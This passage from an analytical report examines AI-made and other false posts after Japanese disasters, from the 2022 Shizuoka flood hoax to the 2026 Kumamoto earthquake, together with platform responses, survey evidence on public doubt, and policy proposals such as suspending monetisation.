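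No published account mentions an investigation, an arrest or a charge. Reports from the autumn of 2022 may have appeared too early to record an arrest, since police took three months to make one in the Kumamoto case and almost seven in the Noto case. *Disaster and Disinformation* is better evidence because it dates from 2025 or later. It describes both arrests, but its account of the Shizuoka poster mentions only his interview with Hori. He was probably never arrested, though police may have made enquiries and decided against going further without this becoming public.

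## What later disasters in Japan have shown

The Shizuoka hoax prompted two warnings. The first was that anyone could now fake images of a disaster, since a man with no special skills had done it in about a minute. The second, from the media scholar Kazuhiro Taira, was that people might begin to doubt real images. There is now evidence on both, mainly from the earthquakes in the Noto Peninsula in January 2024 and Kumamoto in July 2026.

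### The Noto earthquake of 2024

X, formerly Twitter, counted the main kinds of false post after the Noto earthquake, and AI-made pictures were not among them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the company's figures in its 2024 white paper. About 100,000 posts contained the words "artificial earthquake", a theory that somebody had set off the earthquake on purpose. That figure counts every post with those words, so it may include many that rejected the theory. About 21,000 other posts involved false calls for rescue, about 350 asked for bogus donations, and about 200 described gangs of thieves in the area. In its account of Noto, the ministry treats convincing AI fakes as a future danger.

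The white paper also reports a more useful comparison between disasters, made by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. The institute's system analysed a tenth of the Japanese-language posts on X and picked out those describing damage or asking for help. In the first 24 hours after the Noto earthquake it found 1,091 calls for rescue, of which the researchers judged 104 to be hoaxes. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, which produced the lion rumour, the figures were 573 calls, one of them an apparent hoax. The share of hoaxes rose from about 0.2% to nearly 10%. The researchers looked for addresses that did not exist and compared posts with news reports, but they did not check on the ground, so some of their judgements may be wrong. Such errors are unlikely to explain so large an increase.

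These hoaxes consisted mostly of words and an address, which anyone could have typed in 2016. They could also send rescuers to the wrong place, as happened in the Noto case that led to an arrest.

On 2 January 2024, the day after the earthquake, MIC asked LINE Yahoo, X, Meta and Google to deal with false posts under their terms of service. Three days later it told them to report daily. LINE Yahoo said it had increased its monitoring and deleted obvious falsehoods. X labelled irrelevant posts as spam and froze accounts that used QR codes in suspicious appeals for aid. Meta removed some posts that users had reported and offered a Facebook page for exchanging information and requests for help. Google monitored YouTube intensively for a period and made reliable sources easier to find.

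It is hard to know how much difference this made. When the ministry questioned platform companies in February and March, almost none gave a clear total for the posts they had removed or restricted in Japan. The ministry concluded that the companies were not transparent enough.

### The Kumamoto earthquake of 2026

AI fakes were much more prominent after the magnitude 7.1 earthquake of 28 July 2026. Two days later, Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026), in *False Information Everywhere after the Kumamoto Earthquake*, described Japanese social media as full of invented rescue calls and AI-made videos of damage, some of which imitated television news. The South Korean site iNews24 (2026), drawing on reporting by the broadcaster NHK, covered rumours about a deadly explosion at a shopping mall in *"Foreigners Planted Explosives"*. It reported that YouTube videos imitating real broadcasters' bulletins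 about the mall had drawn tens of thousands of views.

Other falsehoods reported in the same article reached more people. A post on X from someone claiming to be buried alive, at an address that did not exist, had more than 300,000 views. Another user posted a map and claimed to have predicted the earthquake and its location, and that post had more than 3.4 million views. These examples give no reason to think that AI videos spread furthest, though they are only the ones journalists noticed, and platforms may count views differently.

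*Absurd! China Dragged In as Japanese Media Refute Rumours*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), reports that the Mainichi Shimbun newspaper found AI-made pictures in some versions of an older kind of rumour, the "artificial earthquake" theory. Another version relied on a photograph of a mushroom-shaped cloud taken before the earthquake. Users in Japan now had the correction tool that was missing in 2022, but corrections often arrived late. Several of these posts already had hundreds of thousands of views by the time corrections appeared beside them.

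On 29 July the Mainichi published a photograph of a 72-year-old man from the town of Hikawa, standing grim-faced in front of his collapsed house. Someone used AI to give him a smile and a V sign, and the fake spread on social media. The South Korean newspaper Herald Business (2026), citing Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun, reported in *AI Manipulation Makes an Earthquake Victim Weep Twice* that people then posted abuse about the man and the whole disaster area, including a wish that the damage had been worse. According to the article, the man reported the matter to the police in early August, and the Mainichi called it extremely regrettable and said it was considering its response, including possible legal action.

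The man's brother had been trapped in the house with a broken arm for about four hours. The man had let the media show his face and use his name so that people across Japan would understand the scale of the destruction, according to *Fake Images of Kumamoto Earthquake Spread Online* (News On Japan, 2026). He told the Yomiuri he felt the altered picture had denied the reality of the disaster.

The photograph altered in the Kumamoto case showed a real man and belonged to a newspaper. Tetsuya Imamura, a professor of intellectual property law at Meiji University, told the Yomiuri that the alteration might be defamatory and might also infringe copyright and the man's rights over his own image. Nobody could have made a similar complaint about the Shizuoka pictures, which showed an imaginary place with no identifiable people.

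Despite these cases, posts that passed off old disaster footage as new reportedly outnumbered AI-made fake videos after the Kumamoto earthquake. This claim comes from *How to See Through Fake Pictures on Social Media* (2026), a page on the Pahoo family's website that summarises reports by the technology site ITmedia News. The page gives no counts, so it is weak evidence, but it fits other reports. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS (2026) reported in *False Information Spreads after Kumamoto's Magnitude 7.1 Earthquake* that old disaster photographs and the escaped-lion rumour were circulating within a day of the earthquake. NHK also found footage of a shopping mall in the Noto earthquake presented as Kumamoto.

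Even in a proper count, checkers will probably miss a larger share of AI fakes than of reused clips, because a reused clip has an original that someone can find and a good AI fake does not. The finding therefore suggests that old footage was still common and effective, but it can't establish how many AI fakes there were.

By then, public authorities had better support for checking posts. Kumamoto's prefectural office was using Spectee Pro, a commercial service that collects social media posts and other information about emergencies, according to Serizawa (2026) in *How Do You See Through Fake Pictures on Social Media?* The service scores posts for suspicious features, assesses the accounts behind them, compares pictures with a database of past disasters and passes them to human checkers. Shizuoka City had proposed monitoring social media after its flood, but its proposal included no such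 procedure.

### From a prank to payment for views

The Shizuoka poster could not have earned money from his prank, because Twitter did not pay users for views at the time. In 2023, X began sharing advertising revenue with popular accounts, which gave people a new reason to post whatever would attract attention in a disaster.

The Noto posts provide some evidence that people responded to this incentive. Yuya Shibuya of the University of Tokyo, whose findings appear in the ministry's white paper, identified copied rescue requests that seemed intended to collect views. Around 90% of the users who posted copies appeared not to speak Japanese. Someone who copies a plea for help in a language they don't normally use is unlikely to be trying to help a neighbour, so payment is a good explanation. This is still an inference from behaviour, because there is no record of the accounts' earnings and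 no confession from their owners. Shibuya also found false rescue calls and requests for bank transfers that seemed designed to take money directly from readers.

The Pahoo family's website describes the same shift after the 2026 earthquake, from pranks towards payment for views and QR-code fraud. It also says that on 9 August X replaced its payment scheme, which had paid for reposted material, with one that pays only for original posts and excludes misinformation and automatically generated content. The change should make copying less profitable, but X still has to identify misinformation, and an AI-made flood picture could look like an original post.

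Some people now spread false disaster posts for money, but the older motives remain. Whoever altered the Hikawa photograph may have done it out of malice or for amusement, and people who spread the "artificial earthquake" theory may believe it. The man arrested over the false Noto rescue call wanted attention.

### Do people now doubt real pictures?

The best evidence on Taira's concern is a survey that MIC presented to an expert panel on 5 November 2026. The online news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports the survey's design and results in *Comments Asking "Is It Real?" after Earthquakes Up 1.7-Fold*. Ministry staff matched three recent earthquakes (off Aomori in December 2025, off Iwate in June 2026 and in Kumamoto in July 2026) by region and size with three earlier ones (in Kumamoto in 2016, in Hokkaido in 2018 and off Yamagata in 2019). For each earthquake, they drew 300 YouTube comments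 at random from the first seven days, 1,800 in all, and used a large language model to sort them.

| Type of comment | 2016–2019 (900 comments) | 2025–2026 (900 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the information, notes uncertainty, draws an inference or suggests it may be false | 35 (3.89%) | 59 (6.56%) |
| Looks for information or shares it, or intends to | 37 (4.11%) | 37 (4.11%) |
| Assesses or corrects a claim using specific evidence | 15 (1.67%) | 16 (1.78%) |

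The share of questioning comments rose about 1.7-fold, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the whole sample contained only 94 such comments. Treating every comment as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.5 for the ratio. The actual uncertainty is greater because people commenting on the same earthquake reply to one another and react to the same videos.

The category also covers more than disbelief in pictures. It includes questions such as "Is this video real?" and comments that acknowledge uncertainty or reason about what might have happened. A language model sorted the comments and could have made mistakes, and YouTube's users may have changed over the decade. Ministry staff warned against generalising from the results, though they thought the results suggested a wider awareness that online information can be unreliable.

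Taira was concerned that people would see a genuine photograph of a flooded street and dismiss it. The figures are a poor measure of this, mainly because they do not separate doubts about genuine videos from doubts about false ones. A person who asked whether a YouTube news bulletin about the Kumamoto mall was real might have been looking at an AI-made imitation. That doubt would be justified, and more of it would be good. To measure whether people are dismissing genuine pictures, researchers would need to show them real and fake disaster pictures and record how often they rejected each, ideally repeating the test over several years.

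The other two rows are less encouraging. More people expressed doubt, but the shares who went on to look for information or correct a claim with evidence stayed about the same. Someone who doubts a picture without checking it may ignore a real warning as easily as a fake one.

Believing false claims still looks like a more common problem than doubting true ones. In spring 2025, MIC surveyed 2,820 people aged 15 and over and asked those who had come across false claims whether they had thought them true. On average, they considered the claims true or probably true 47.7% of the time and false or probably false 26.7% of the time, according to *47.7% Believed False or Mistaken Information, Ministry Survey Finds* (2025). About a quarter of these respondents had passed such claims on. The survey covered false information in general and did not measure how often people wrongly rejected true information.

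### Law, voluntary measures and proposals

As of December 2026, Japan's main law on large platforms is the Information Distribution Platform Act, which parliament passed in May 2024. The ministry explained at the time that the act requires large platforms to respond faster to removal requests and be more open about how they handle them. On 31 August 2026 the ministry added four services to the list of platforms covered, including the art site pixiv and the blogging site note, according to *Ministry Adds pixiv, note and Others to Large Platforms* (INTERNET Watch, 2026). The act concerns violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The man from Hikawa would have grounds to use it, but the Shizuoka pictures would probably fall outside it because they harmed no particular person's rights.

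Platforms' other measures against false disaster posts are largely voluntary. MIC again asked companies to apply their terms of service after earthquakes on 25 and 26 June 2026, the ministry told its panel in July. Such a request is not an order, and it leaves the company to decide which posts break its rules. The free-expression objection is that companies may remove lawful posts to please a ministry that regulates them, while the people who wrote the posts have no official decision to challenge. Yoshimasa Hayashi, then the minister, acknowledged a limit of this kind in an interview about elections. The government cannot step in and declare something misinformation, he told Kuramae and Ito (2026) in *Who Corrects False Information in Elections?*

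The panel questioned Google, LINE Yahoo, TikTok, Meta and X in September and October 2026. All five said they applied the same terms of service in a disaster as at any other time, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. They had therefore not followed an earlier MIC panel's 2024 recommendation that platforms prepare special rules for disasters.

Some platforms already use labels on AI images, and at least one of the five companies requires users to label pictures they made with AI. An honest user would comply, but the Shizuoka poster, who made up a story about using a drone to make his pictures believable, presumably would not. If a platform adds labels itself, a mistake could discredit a genuine photograph, the harm that concerned Taira. Panel members discussing posts that violate people's rights thought the state would find it hard to require warning labels and similar measures across the board, but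 could publish recommended examples.

Several companies also give priority to trusted sources in a disaster. This restricts speech less than removal does, because false posts stay online while official information becomes easier to find. Deciding which sources to trust is difficult. MIC's working group concluded that it could not yet set common standards for which sources are reliable or how prominently platforms should display them. A rule that always favoured official sources could also make residents' accurate reports harder to find when the authorities are slow, as Shizuoka City was in September 2022.

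The proposal aimed most directly at the newer motive is to suspend monetisation, or stop paying users for posts that draw views. In May 2024 MIC's staff suggested that platforms that pay users should set special rules for disasters. The working group later regarded suspension as a lighter restriction than deletion, but still a restriction on expression and on people's freedom to earn money. It concluded that a general requirement to stop payments for vaguely defined "harmful information" needed careful consideration for the time being. It was willing to consider a legal measure limited to clearly defined situations such as disasters, where the public interest might outweigh the right to earn.

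Even under that narrower version, lawmakers would have to decide when a disaster begins and ends, which posts and kinds of income the rule covers, and what to do about users abroad, who seem to have made many of the copied Noto posts. Stopping payment for every post about a disaster would be simpler than judging each one, but it would penalise a resident who filmed real floodwater. Neither version would have deterred the Shizuoka poster, who was not being paid.

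The government has gone further on elections than on disasters. *Draft Guideline for Major Social Networks on False Election Information* (Akinai, 2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 MIC published a draft guideline recommending that large platforms suspend monetisation and put warnings on AI images. The ministry invited comments until 24 November. The draft does not cover disasters, and in November the panel was still discussing what to ask of companies and public authorities on that subject.

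Neither the 2024 white paper nor the ministry's July 2026 paper on disasters names the Shizuoka case, and there is no evidence that it caused any of these policies. The July paper does list AI-made footage and footage from other disasters among the false images that spread after heavy rain.

### The case in teaching

The case has had a clearer use in education. In 2025, Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo, was using it to teach people about false information. This fits the recommendation of MIC's earlier panel to tell people about past disaster hoaxes before the next disaster, when they have time to think about them. The Shizuoka case suits that purpose because the poster admitted what he had done and explained how, so teachers can tell the class that the pictures were fake.

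Teachers need to choose the lesson carefully. Pupils who learn to look for a warped roofline will be poorly prepared for current fakes, and if they learn only that pictures can be fake, they may become the indiscriminate doubters Taira had in mind. Asking where and when the supposed drone flew, and then looking for another source, is an exercise that will stay useful for longer. In February 2026, MIC released a game that gives players similar practice with false posts on social media after a disaster.
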